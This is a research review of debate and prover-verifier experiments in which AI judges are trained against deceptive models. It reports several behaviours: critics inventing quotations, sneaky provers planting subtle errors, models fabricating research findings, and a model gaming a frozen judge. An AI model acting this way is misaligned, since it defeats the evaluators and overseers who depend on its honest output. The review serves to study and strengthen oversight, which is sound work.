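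The rival can also search for false objections to true reports. If each objection has a one in 10,000 chance of fooling the reviewer, a rival that drafts 10,000 of them can get a safe bridge rejected 63% of the time, unless the honest contractor is allowed to reply.

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, debate raised a frozen judge's accuracy to 88.9%. Both players searched by simulating 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar also got to try all nine false digits for each image, and was counted as winning if any of them worked. If the nine lies had been independent and equally good, each would have needed only a 1.3% chance of success to produce this result. But the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, so some lies must have had a far better chance than others.

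Restricting the liar's search helped the judge a great deal, because a deceiver who must commit early has fewer ways to avoid being caught. The 88.9% figure comes from a version in which the liar had to commit to a digit before the first pixel. When the liar could change its claim during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, the same change lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 59.7%. The experiment doesn't show how much the honest player contributed, though, because it compared these results with those from random pixels, not with those from a liar who faced no opponent.

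Arnesen, Rein and Michael made that comparison with language models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The questions tested comprehension of short stories, and the judge could see only the passages that the players quoted. One model trained by debating copies of itself, and another trained as a lone consultant, arguing for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The researchers expected the consultant to be hard to judge, citing Wen and colleagues (2024), who showed that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their evaluators on complex tasks.

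The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, but showed no trend as the consultant improved. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself more. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the players on a second judge that neither had trained against. The correlation between success with the first judge and success with the second was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultant had learned more tricks that worked only on the judge it trained against, while the debater had learned something more general.

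Refutation seems to have contributed little, however. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side, neither of whom could see the other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate with single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as with two-turn debates. So most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, which gives little support to the claim that lies lose because opponents refute them. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger models might find strategies that confuse the judge.

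Honesty may have an advantage because models may argue less well for claims they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with 145 moral and other subjective questions. They treated a model as believing a position if the model chose it consistently, even when they rephrased the question. Four models then debated, with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But another model, comparing arguments in pairs, rated the insincere ones as higher in quality.

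This is weak evidence about truth, because the questions had no correct answers. At most it shows that debaters do better when they argue for what they believe, which would also help a debater whose belief is false. The models also were not trained to debate, and a model rewarded for defending positions it rejects might well get better at it. When the models could choose a side, they already tended to pick the one that matched the description they were given of the judge, even though it conflicted with their own beliefs.

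The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues put an opponent under much more training pressure. With a critic, the solver did not start impersonating other participants, and its peak accuracy rose enough to close about 45% of the gap between the lone solver and one rewarded for correct answers. But the critic had to keep learning. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, the solver did no better than with no critic, or did worse. We would expect this from the arithmetic if the deceiver's search keeps growing while the opponent's does not.

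Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and these solvers ended up about as accurate as the others. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This is encouraging for problems the solver can solve, but on problems it can't, a persuasive falsehood may be the easiest thing to find.

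The critics also learned to make unfair objections. With the normal judge, they pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. With a weakened judge, they invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, as the limit on critique length did in their experiment. They contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solvers more accurate while critics increasingly won with spurious objections. The solver in that work had nearly mastered the problems before training began, which may partly explain the difference.

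How much an opponent helps also depends on its skill relative to the judge's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of debaters and judges and found a benefit in three. In those three, a critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The judge also checked the solution less often after a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarize.

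A reduction of that size is valuable when the solver makes honest mistakes, but it would help much less against a deceiver with many tries. If a judge went from accepting 30% of wrong answers to accepting 20%, the deceiver would need five tries on average instead of about three. To stop a persistent search, the critic would have to reduce the error rate by a factor of thousands, and none of these experiments shows a reduction close to that.

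The judge may be the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues gave critics the correct answers during training to see how much they could improve. The critics learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. An honest advocate can therefore find the flaw and still fail to persuade the judge.

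## Whether corrections last, and why training can cycle

The calculations about the deceiver's search assumed that every correction is permanent. But if the reviewer forgets old lessons while learning new ones, the contractor can reuse a trick she once knew how to catch instead of searching for a new one. The retention premise rules this out, but training a neural network does not guarantee retention.

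### Two tricks and one afternoon

Suppose the reviewer has time to check either the soil tests in a report or its span numbers, but not both. She has been checking spans, so the contractor forges soil tests. When the town finds out, she switches to soil tests, and he goes back to misquoting spans. She then returns to checking spans, and he returns to forging soil tests. Each responds sensibly to what the other is doing, but they end up back where they started.

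If the town gives her a full day, she checks for both tricks. Neither trick works, so the contractor has nothing to switch to, and she gains nothing by dropping a check. Two tricks alone are therefore not enough to cause a cycle. A cycle also requires either a trade-off, in which guarding against one trick leaves her open to the other, or forgetting, in which she could make both checks but loses the habit of one while practicing the other.

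A human judge can miss an old trick because she has forgotten it or because she doesn't have time to check for every trick she knows. A written list would solve the first problem but not the second. A neural network can have versions of both. Training adjusts the same parameters to fix every kind of error, so a new correction can undo an earlier one even if some setting of the parameters would handle both errors. A network that is too small may have no such setting.

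Even a mild trade-off can keep the cycle going. Suppose the contractor has ten tricks and she has time to check for nine. If he can tell which one she skips, he gets past her every time until she skips a different one. If she picks the skipped check at random for each report, he gets past her one time in ten, and neither can do better.

### Learning in circles

The game with two tricks has a simple mathematical form. Let the reviewer check spans with probability 1/2 + x and soil tests otherwise. Let the contractor forge soil tests with probability 1/2 + y and misquote spans otherwise. He succeeds whenever she checks the wrong thing, which happens with probability

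(1/2 + x)(1/2 + y) + (1/2 − x)(1/2 − y) = 1/2 + 2xy.

So he wants to maximize xy, and she wants to minimize it. At the equilibrium, x and y are both zero, which means each of them in effect tosses a coin, and half of the false reports get through.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses the function f(x, y) = xy to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs) are hard to train. In a GAN, one neural network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, much as a judge tries to tell false claims from true ones.

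Suppose both players learn by gradient steps, each moving in the direction that most improves its own result against the opponent's present play. The judge replaces x with x − ηy, and the deceiver replaces y with y + ηx, where η sets the size of the step. If both move at once, their squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the terms in xy cancel. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so the distance itself grows about 1.6 times in 100 steps. Meanwhile the players go around the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

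*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the growth geometrically. Players who adjusted continuously would move in a circle, but a step of any length follows a straight line and ends slightly outside the circle. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it. In the town, where no probability can exceed 1, the drift would push the reviewer toward alternating between checking almost only spans and almost only soil tests.

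Taking turns stops the drift, because x² + y² − ηxy stays constant if the deceiver sees the judge's new x before changing y. For η = 0.1, the distance stays within about 5% of its starting value, and the players circle forever. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), people who train GANs mostly take turns, although a large body of theory covers simultaneous steps.

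Other methods do reach the equilibrium. In the extragradient method, the players work out where an ordinary step would take them both. Then, from their current position, they take the step that would be best from that predicted point. The judge therefore responds to where the deceiver is heading. The table compares the three methods for η = 0.1, without limits on x and y.

| Method | Effect of each step on the squared distance | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
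|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | multiplies it by 1 + η² | 1.64 times the start | 145 times |
| Alternating steps | raises or lowers it slightly | within 5% of the start | within 5% |
| Extragradient steps | multiplies it by 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.61 times the start | 0.007 times |

The extragradient method computes two gradients for every step. The optimistic gradient method computes only one, because it assumes that each player's gradient will keep changing as it did in the previous step. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) cites proofs that both methods close the remaining distance to a solution at a steady percentage rate in games of this general form.

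These guarantees have conditions. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) shows that optimistic steps can fail to converge if they are too large (for xy, an η above about 0.58) and that they diverge if the game has no equilibrium. Real training also estimates gradients from small samples, which makes them noisy. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) says earlier work had analyzed the extragradient method with noise only in special cases, and adds averaging with periodic restarts to handle the noise. When Gidel and colleagues tried methods from this family on GANs, two measures of image quality improved by 4–6% over an earlier system.

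More importantly for the town, these methods only bring the players to the equilibrium, where half of the false reports still get through.

### Averages that settle while play does not

The average of a player's strategies over time can approach the equilibrium even if the current strategy never does. When players take turns, each of the judge's steps changes x by −ηy. Adding up T steps gives

average of y = (x at the start − x at the end) / (ηT).

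As long as x stays within limits, the average of y shrinks toward zero as T grows. For example, if both players' rates swing between 20% and 80% and η = 0.1, then after 1,000 steps the contractor's average rate of forging soil tests is within one percentage point of 50%, though his current rate could be anywhere in that range. If both players instead move at the same time, and nothing limits x, then x grows so fast that even the averages move away from the equilibrium.

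Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that such circling is common. They study players who track how well each strategy would have done so far and shift toward the better ones without switching entirely to the best. Several standard learning methods work this way. When two such players learn continuously in a zero-sum game, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often, provided the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses every available strategy some of the time.

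The proof follows a cloud of starting points. How fast a strategy's score changes depends on the opponent's choices, not the player's own, so the cloud can change shape but its volume stays constant. A certain measure of distance from the equilibrium also stays constant, which keeps the cloud within a bounded region. Poincaré proved in 1890 that under these conditions almost every point must keep returning close to where it started. If the players converged, the cloud would have to shrink to a point, which its constant volume prevents.

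Yet over a time t, the average payoff of each of these players falls short of what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned by at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. If neither player in a zero-sum game could have done much better with a fixed strategy, their average play must be close to an equilibrium.

If no equilibrium uses certain strategies, play moves away from them, and any cycling happens among the rest. A reviewer with a full day can check spans, soil tests or both, and at every equilibrium she checks both. The theorem therefore implies that she will learn to check both and that the cycle between the two checks will die out.

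Neural networks complicate matters because training changes their strategies only indirectly, through their parameters. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, analyze simple games of this kind and find that cycles persist. Averaging recovers the equilibrium in some cases. Training can also get stuck at a point that isn't a solution to the game, because small changes to the players' parameters no longer affect what they do.

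### What circling costs the judge

Suppose the reviewer's and contractor's rates keep circling between 20% and 80%. The contractor's success rate stays between about 41% and 59% and averages 50%, as it would at the equilibrium. A developer who saw only these success rates would notice little wrong. But if the developer ends training and freezes the judge when it is checking spans 80% of the time, the judge can no longer react, and a deceiver that always forges soil tests will succeed 80% of the time.

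A developer can avoid this by using the average judge, which means saving copies of the judge from the whole cycle and choosing one at random for each claim. Neither trick then works more than about half the time. Averaging the copies' parameters would take fewer resources but is not equivalent, because a network halfway between two good judges may be a bad judge.

Random choice also protects the town only if the contractor can't resubmit, since he would almost certainly succeed within ten tries.

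Averaging has worked well in games. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, note that related learning methods produced programs that play poker better than any human. They prove that when players take turns, and the game has an equilibrium in which both use every strategy, the error of the average falls in proportion to 1/T over T steps. When players move simultaneously, the error seems to fall only as 1/√T, so cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many steps instead of ten.

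### Honesty that comes and goes

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle because debaters forget. Both debaters learn to be honest and, along the way, to expose lies. Once neither lies, they stop practicing that skill and may lose it. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

This cycle can occur even if keeping the ability to expose a lie doesn't make a debater worse at anything else. While there are no lies to expose, training doesn't reward the debater for keeping that ability. If one network plays both sides, as Irving and colleagues suggest, both sides lose it at once.

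The severity of the cycle probably depends on how quickly debaters lose and regain their skill at refuting lies. Debaters choose their words partly at random during training, so even honest ones may occasionally produce a lie. If the skill fades slowly, these occasional lies will start to win a little more often, and the debaters will get some practice at refuting them before they have forgotten much. If they forget quickly and relearn slowly, lying could become common before either debater can refute it.

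Irving and colleagues draw a related distinction when discussing debaters that might manipulate the judge. Training is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout, and also if the contest corrects sudden, large lapses into dishonesty. A system that is safe only because its debaters have stayed honest would probably not withstand a large disturbance.

### A judge who has learned to trust

A judge can bring lying back even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a rival firm objects to 90% of false reports and 30% of true ones. If half of all reports are false, an objection raises the probability that a report is false to 75%, and the reviewer rejects it. Now suppose the contractors become honest, so that only 1% of reports are false. An objection then raises the probability to 3%, and a reviewer who goes with whatever seems more likely will accept the report anyway. The rival then has no reason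 to keep objecting, and contractors can start lying again. The reviewer will heed objections again only when more than a quarter of reports are false.

In a debate, the player who answers first can choose the best answer, so a judge may come to expect that the first speaker is right. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. The second speaker offers a total for each half of the list, as in the prime-counting debate, and asks the first to say which is wrong. The first speaker refuses to give any details, since they would give its opponent something to attack, and wins because the judge expects the first speaker to be right.

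Even catching the first speaker in a lie may not help, because the judge can treat the lie as a slip that doesn't affect the main answer. Early in training, when both debaters are usually wrong, a judge who learns that one of them lied still knows little about whether the other is right. A judge who votes for the more likely answer therefore gives a weak signal both at the start of training and after training has succeeded.

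The reviewer could weigh how much worse it is to accept an unsafe bridge than to reject a safe one. If it is 99 times worse, she will heed objections once about one report in 300 is false. This allows far fewer lies, but still some.

She could also commit to a rule, such as always checking the page the rival cites and basing her decision on what she finds there. Her verdict would then no longer depend on how much she trusts contractors. Anil and colleagues found a similar advantage for judges that commit before the prover does. But the longer the contractors stay honest, the more these checks will seem like a waste of time, and the harder the rule will be to keep.

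In a debate on a yes-or-no question, the developer can assign the two sides at random. Half of the assigned claims are then false, and the judge has no reason to trust one player more than the other. However, this always rewards one player for defending a falsehood. In the 2018 proposal, both players could argue for the same answer, which avoided this problem.

### What it costs to remember

One defense against forgetting is a pool of past opponents. The developer saves copies of the players throughout training, and each player practices against old copies as well as the current opponent. A judge that still faces old deceivers is less likely to forget how to catch their tricks. According to Irving and colleagues, a pool can sometimes prevent bad cycles but isn't always necessary. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used a pool, but later versions did not.

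Training a judge against a pool of saved deceivers leaves less time to train it against the newest one. If a judge spends half its training on 100 saved deceivers, each of them gets 0.5% of the training and the current deceiver gets 50%. If the judge then learns half as fast from the current deceiver, while that deceiver searches as fast as before, the deceiver may find new deceptions faster than the judge can counter them.

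The pool also contains only tricks that have already been found. To prevent the honesty cycle, it would have to include earlier debaters that still lied, and practice against them might not help against better lies.

Storing old false claims and mixing them into later training takes less compute than running old deceivers. Kirchner and colleagues did something similar when they trained each new judge partly on solutions from earlier rounds. But stored claims stay fixed, while a saved deceiver that keeps training could adapt its claims to the judge. The judge may learn to recognize the stored examples without learning why they are false. Reusing old examples also preserves errors in the feedback. If a sound report was once labeled false because of a faulty survey, the judge is trained on that mistake again in every later round.

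Neither method removes a trade-off. A reviewer who keeps seeing both forged soil tests and wrong spans will learn to split her afternoons evenly between checking for each. She will stop swinging widely from one to the other, but half of the false reports will still get through until the town gives her more time or a faster way to check.

### Settled but still exploitable

Training can also settle at a point where the judge is still easy to fool. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that gradient learning can converge to points that are not equilibria. At such a point, at least one player could do better by changing its own strategy slightly, but training pulls the players back whenever they leave.

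For example, suppose the judge controls x, the deceiver controls y, and the deceiver gains, and the judge loses, 2xy + x² + y²/2. Small gradient steps bring x and y to 0. While x is 0, the deceiver would gain y²/2 by moving y away from zero in either direction. During training it can't keep this gain, because the judge moves x the opposite way until the deceiver does better by moving y back toward zero. If a developer then freezes the judge at x = 0, the judge can no longer respond. With η = 0.1, any nonzero y grows by 10% with each further step, and the deceiver's gain keeps growing.

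Corrections can also last without the judge ever becoming sound. The reviewer learning the bridge's 30-tonne limit never repeated a mistake, but contractors could still fool her with smaller and smaller lies.

Irving and colleagues raise a similar doubt about debate. Training in practice only approximates optimal play, so they hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but not deliberately mislead the judge. They call this hope "far from a solid argument."

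The deceiver's success rate during training won't reliably show which of these problems a judge has, since in the game with two tricks that rate stays near 50% whether the players circle or settle. A developer can learn more by testing the current judge against saved deceivers from every earlier round, as researchers have done with Go programs and their attackers. If old deceivers that had stopped working succeed again, the judge has lost some of its corrections. If they all fail, the developer can freeze the judge and train a new deceiver against it. If the new deceiver succeeds, the judge has kept its corrections but is still exploitable, and a larger pool of old opponents would not have helped. If it fails, the judge may be sound, or the new deceiver may have needed more training.

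## Experiments that train judge and deceiver together

In 2021, Anil and colleagues tested judges this way, freezing them and then giving the prover more resources. One of their two tasks was the hidden-bit problem, in which a prover holding a 0 cannot send a 1. The other used 10-by-10-pixel images, each containing one blue or red plus sign. The prover sees the whole image and always argues that the plus is blue. The judge sees only part of it, and the prover's message suggests where to look. If the plus is blue, the prover does best to send its location, but if it is red, the prover can only point to the patch that looks most like a blue plus.

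High accuracy during joint training can be misleading, because the judge may have learned to spot an irrelevant habit of the prover instead of checking the claim. If a contractor puts all his false reports in green binders, a reviewer can catch them by rejecting every green binder, but this stops working when the contractor switches to another color.

Anil and colleagues attacked each frozen judge in two ways. They trained the prover further, and they used a powerful optimizer to adjust individual messages to maximize the judge's confidence in a "yes". Both attacks approximate the theoretically preferred order of moves, in which the judge commits first and the prover responds.

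The judge that had trained against an adversarial prover did very well. In the image task, it accepted every true claim and rejected every false one from the retrained prover. It also rejected 99% of false claims backed by optimized messages. A judge trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer accepted every false claim. (The tables label these figures "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true. But a judge that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero, so they must give the share of false claims rejected.)

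These figures are favorable because Anil and colleagues report the best of four training runs, at the point in training where the judge best withstood the attacks. The judge's performance fluctuated throughout training. The task also suits the judge, because a message can direct its attention but can't change the color of a plus, so the judge can refute a false message by looking at the patch.

### Helpful and sneaky players

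In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the judge had no image to check and had to find the flaw in the text. They added about 100,000 synthetic problems to the grade-school math questions and split the training problems in half so the judge and the players never trained on the same ones. The prompts for both player roles asked for a clear explanation of the solution, and the sneaky role's prompt also asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer.

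The judge and the player returned to their original weights each round, and only the judge's training examples changed. These came from the original model and the players of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The total number of examples stayed the same, so each round's tricks made up a smaller share as the rounds went on.

The judge gives every solution a score, and Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of turning scores into rewards. Suppose the sneaky player writes four solutions to a problem, with an average score of 0.5:

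| Solution | Judge's score | Relative rule | Correctness-first rule | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Right, fairly convincing | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, very unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The relative rule compares each solution's score from the judge with the average. A solution that scores above average gains the difference if it suits the player's role and loses the difference if it doesn't. A solution that scores below average loses one point. The correctness-first rule gives solutions that suit the role the judge's score and gives all others −2. When the reward was the judge's score alone, the player had no role to follow.

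Under the relative rule, the sneaky player needed more training steps in later rounds to make its wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful player's right ones. Under the correctness-first rule, which led to the early decline mentioned above, the number of steps rose only from round 5 onward.

The table suggests why. The correctness-first rule rewards an unconvincing wrong solution more than a convincing right one, so the sneaky player quickly learned to be wrong and only slowly learned to be convincing. To check whether the judge could have been relying on differences in style, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the correctness-first rule, the small model could do this easily throughout training. Under the relative rule, it could do so easily by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. The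 judge seems to learn more from a deceiver whose solutions resemble the honest player's.

### How the size of the judge mattered

Because the two roles shared one set of weights, practice at being helpful might itself have slowed the sneaky player down. That is why Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the judges with separate, freshly trained deceivers, one for each reward rule. The table adds their smallest and largest judges to the two sizes already described:

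| Judge's pretraining compute, relative to the player's | What happened |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training was unstable, and the players wrote poor, barely readable solutions |
| One thousandth | Attacks took longer over the rounds, but two of the three kinds still worked until round 4 |
| One hundredth | No attack worked after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The judge did not become harder to fool, and the players were accurate but hard to follow |

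Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest judge may have been unable to check the solutions. The largest judge's failure is more surprising, since one would expect a more capable judge to be harder to fool. The researchers think a sneaky player can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that closely resembles it. If so, a developer who wants a robust judge has to consider how closely the judge resembles the deceiver as well as how capable it is. But the researchers could not rule out poor tuning in either case.

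A judge can become robust to one way of searching for its errors without becoming equally robust to another. When judges were trained against players rewarded only for the score, the player trained in each round until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, which generally took longer in later rounds. But when Kirchner and colleagues attacked two of these judges with players trained under the other two rules, later judges were only sometimes harder to fool.

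Because every deceiver started from its original weights, the number of steps measures the training needed to learn each exploit from that starting point. A contractor who starts from scratch each time might need one month to learn his first trick, two to learn his second and three to learn his third. If he remembers his earlier tricks, each new one may take him only one more month. The experiment shows that later exploits lie further from the original model, but not that a deceiver that keeps its skills between rounds would have to work harder each time.

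### Subtler errors and a flawed test

The sneaky player's wrong solutions improved as the judge did. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution, the worst portion still received a very low rating in later rounds, but the average rating rose. This suggests that the wrong solutions more often had one serious flaw and otherwise sound steps. In one example from round 3, the player divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it buys four gallons instead of three. The later steps are all consistent with that mistake.

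Some of the later errors were obvious. Another solution from round 3 counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get about 17. The judge gave that solution a high score too.

People also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, although they still labeled a fairly high share correctly. If this result is right, training a small model to catch lies has a drawback for oversight, because it would leave people with lies that they are worse at catching. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that the result comes from a possibly flawed pilot study. Ten people judged the solutions, with a minute for each, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue alone could explain the decline in their accuracy, but practice could also have hidden part of a real decline.

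The test of the helpful player's solutions was much better. Its 75 participants saw solutions from different rounds in random order and had 45 seconds for each. They made nearly 16,000 judgments, and nobody told them whether they were right. They were more accurate and faster on solutions from later rounds. By the end of training, the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

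By contrast, a model trained only to get the right answer began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text, though its answers were still right. The helpful player was less accurate than this model, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

### Separating the answer from the argument

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the helpful player and 80% for the model trained only on correctness. They tried to avoid this tax by splitting the work between two models. They first trained a solver to get the right answer, then froze it. A  second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions for the judge. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its honest role and argue for a wrong answer in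 its sneaky role, where it was given the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

The judge had 1.5 billion parameters and the translator 7 billion. As in the earlier experiment, the labels came from problems with known answers, and both models restarted each round. But the judge's training gave each round's solutions twice the weight of the previous round's, so by round 8, solutions from the original translator counted for less than half a percent of the total. This weighting teaches the judge more about recent tricks but risks teaching it too little about old ones.

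The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Honest translator | 56.9% |
| Helpful player in a re-run of the older method | 22.3% |

The last figure is weak evidence about the older method, because Kim and Lee used different models and training algorithms and gave the sneaky player the correct answers. They also note that the helpful player had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of its loss of accuracy.

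Their limited evidence also suggests that deceiving the judge takes more training in later rounds. The sneaky translator needed more steps to become convincing in round 2 than in round 1, though they trained for eight rounds and plot only these two. In the re-run of the older method, the sneaky player failed to catch up with the helpful one in round 4, even after eight passes through the full set of problems, so they stopped there. Their judge may therefore have been hardest to fool under the method they were trying to replace.

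Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. They observe that the honest translator's solutions became shorter and better structured, but their own example shows why that may not make them easier to check. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The honest translator from round 8 works out 42 and 126 and answers 168. The sneaky one works out the same two numbers and answers 126. Neither solution shows the addition, so the judge has to do it to tell which answer is right.

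### Corrupting one step at a time

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) had the judge and deceiver compete over individual steps of a solution. Their judge is a process reward model, which assesses each step instead of only the final answer. The deceiver rewrites a correct step. It earns a point if the new step is wrong and the judge accepts it, and nothing if the judge catches the error. It loses a point if the new step is still correct.

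A program produces the labels by comparing the new step with the original, for instance by simplifying both formulas or evaluating them at test values. Nobody has to mark individual errors by hand, but the developer needs a correct worked solution to every training problem.

The deceiver's errors became harder to see as training went on. One problem concerns a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the deceiver miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found a chance of 2/6 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, and averaged them to get 1/4. But an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

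The judge and the deceiver started from the same model with 8 billion parameters. Half of the judge's examples were correct steps, and half were false steps by the current deceiver and earlier versions of it. The two took turns, using the optimistic gradient method to limit cycling. Without that method, the accuracy of a solver guided by the judge fell from 85.2% to 79.2% on three sets of problems. This suggests that limiting cycling helps with real networks as well as in simple mathematical games.

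Juneja and colleagues report that their judge raised solvers' accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier judge of this type, and by 5.3 points on the JEEBench benchmark. But a simple average of their detailed results over four solvers and five benchmarks gives a gain of about 2.3 points, and the average gain on JEEBench is 3.1. The reported 5.3 is closer to the average gain on another benchmark, OlympiadBench.

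These gains show that practice against a deceiver can make a judge more useful to an honest solver. Juneja and colleagues did not measure how much training the deceiver needed at each stage, so we can't tell whether the judge also became harder to fool.

The judge still tended to miss errors in which a solver applied a theorem where it doesn't hold. For example, it accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate one by one. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their deceiver was too weak to invent errors of this kind, so the judge never practiced on them.

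This may also explain why enlarging the deceiver from 8 to 13 billion parameters raised solvers' accuracy more than enlarging the judge by the same amount. Enlarging both raised accuracy by about 3.8 points. A developer who wants a robust judge may therefore have to build a very capable deceiver.

### Passing for a reference answer

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on reference answers to a set of questions, mixed with answers from a model in training. The labels recorded where each answer came from, not whether it was true. The judge learned to estimate the probability that an answer came from the reference set, and that probability was the model's only reward.

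On a question with one correct answer, the only way to pass for a reference is to be right. Bou and colleagues tried three tasks whose answers a program could check, and used the program only to measure the results. The table compares judges of different sizes with training that rewarded correct answers directly (B stands for billions of parameters):

| Task | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Direct reward for correct answers |
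|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Combining given numbers to reach a target | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Deriving a molecule's chemical formula | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

Larger judges did better on all three tasks, and some tasks needed a judge much larger than the model it was training. On the first two tasks, training with a judge beat direct rewards by a small amount that is within the margin of error, and it also ran for longer. On the chemistry task, a model that only imitated the reference answers reached 94.5%.

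A co-trained judge also proved more useful than a frozen one. Bou and colleagues trained models to write scientific abstracts, using biomedical papers as references but without telling the models the field. One model trained against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown each abstract beside a real one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The model's reward kept rising, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, outside the target field. The model with a co-trained judge learned to write about biomedical topics, and its abstracts stayed varied. The two judges were different models and gave rewards in different forms, so co-training may not account for the whole difference.

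The last task shows a limit of this kind of label. Given only the title of a research grant, a model had to write an abstract that could pass for the real one. People with or working toward biomedical doctorates then tried to tell which of the two abstracts was generated. They mistook the real abstract for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before the model's training. Guessing would give 50%. A panel of five language models made the same mistake about 35% of the time, up from at most 4%.

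The later abstracts argued more coherently and supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings. The model must have invented those findings, since it was given only a title. The judge could not check whether anyone had done the experiments, and training rewarded text that read as if someone had. When a judge can no longer tell the two kinds of answer apart in multiplication, the model has learned to multiply, but with abstracts it may only have learned to make up plausible findings.

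In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the model found new ways to fool it, then recovered. Its accuracy on stored abstracts from earlier in training stayed high, so it seems to have learned to catch new tricks without forgetting the old ones. But it kept practicing on the stored abstracts, so the experiment shows that rehearsal can preserve corrections but doesn't show whether they would last without it.

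The contest also didn't fully test the judge's strength. Bou and colleagues wanted to improve the model's writing, and a judge that always catches the model gives it nothing to learn from, so they skipped some of the judge's training whenever it became too accurate.

Other co-trained systems also rely on outside information. According to Bou and colleagues, PRIME, TANGO and AIRL-S train a judge alongside a model but require checking whether final answers are correct. GAD instead trains its judge to tell a stronger model's answers from a weaker one's.

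Several systems that their developers describe as co-evolving update the judge's written criteria but leave its weights fixed. This is like giving the reviewer a new checklist without further training. The checklist helps her catch errors she had overlooked but can recognize, such as a wrong span number. However, it does little to help her catch a forged soil test if she can't tell it from a real one.

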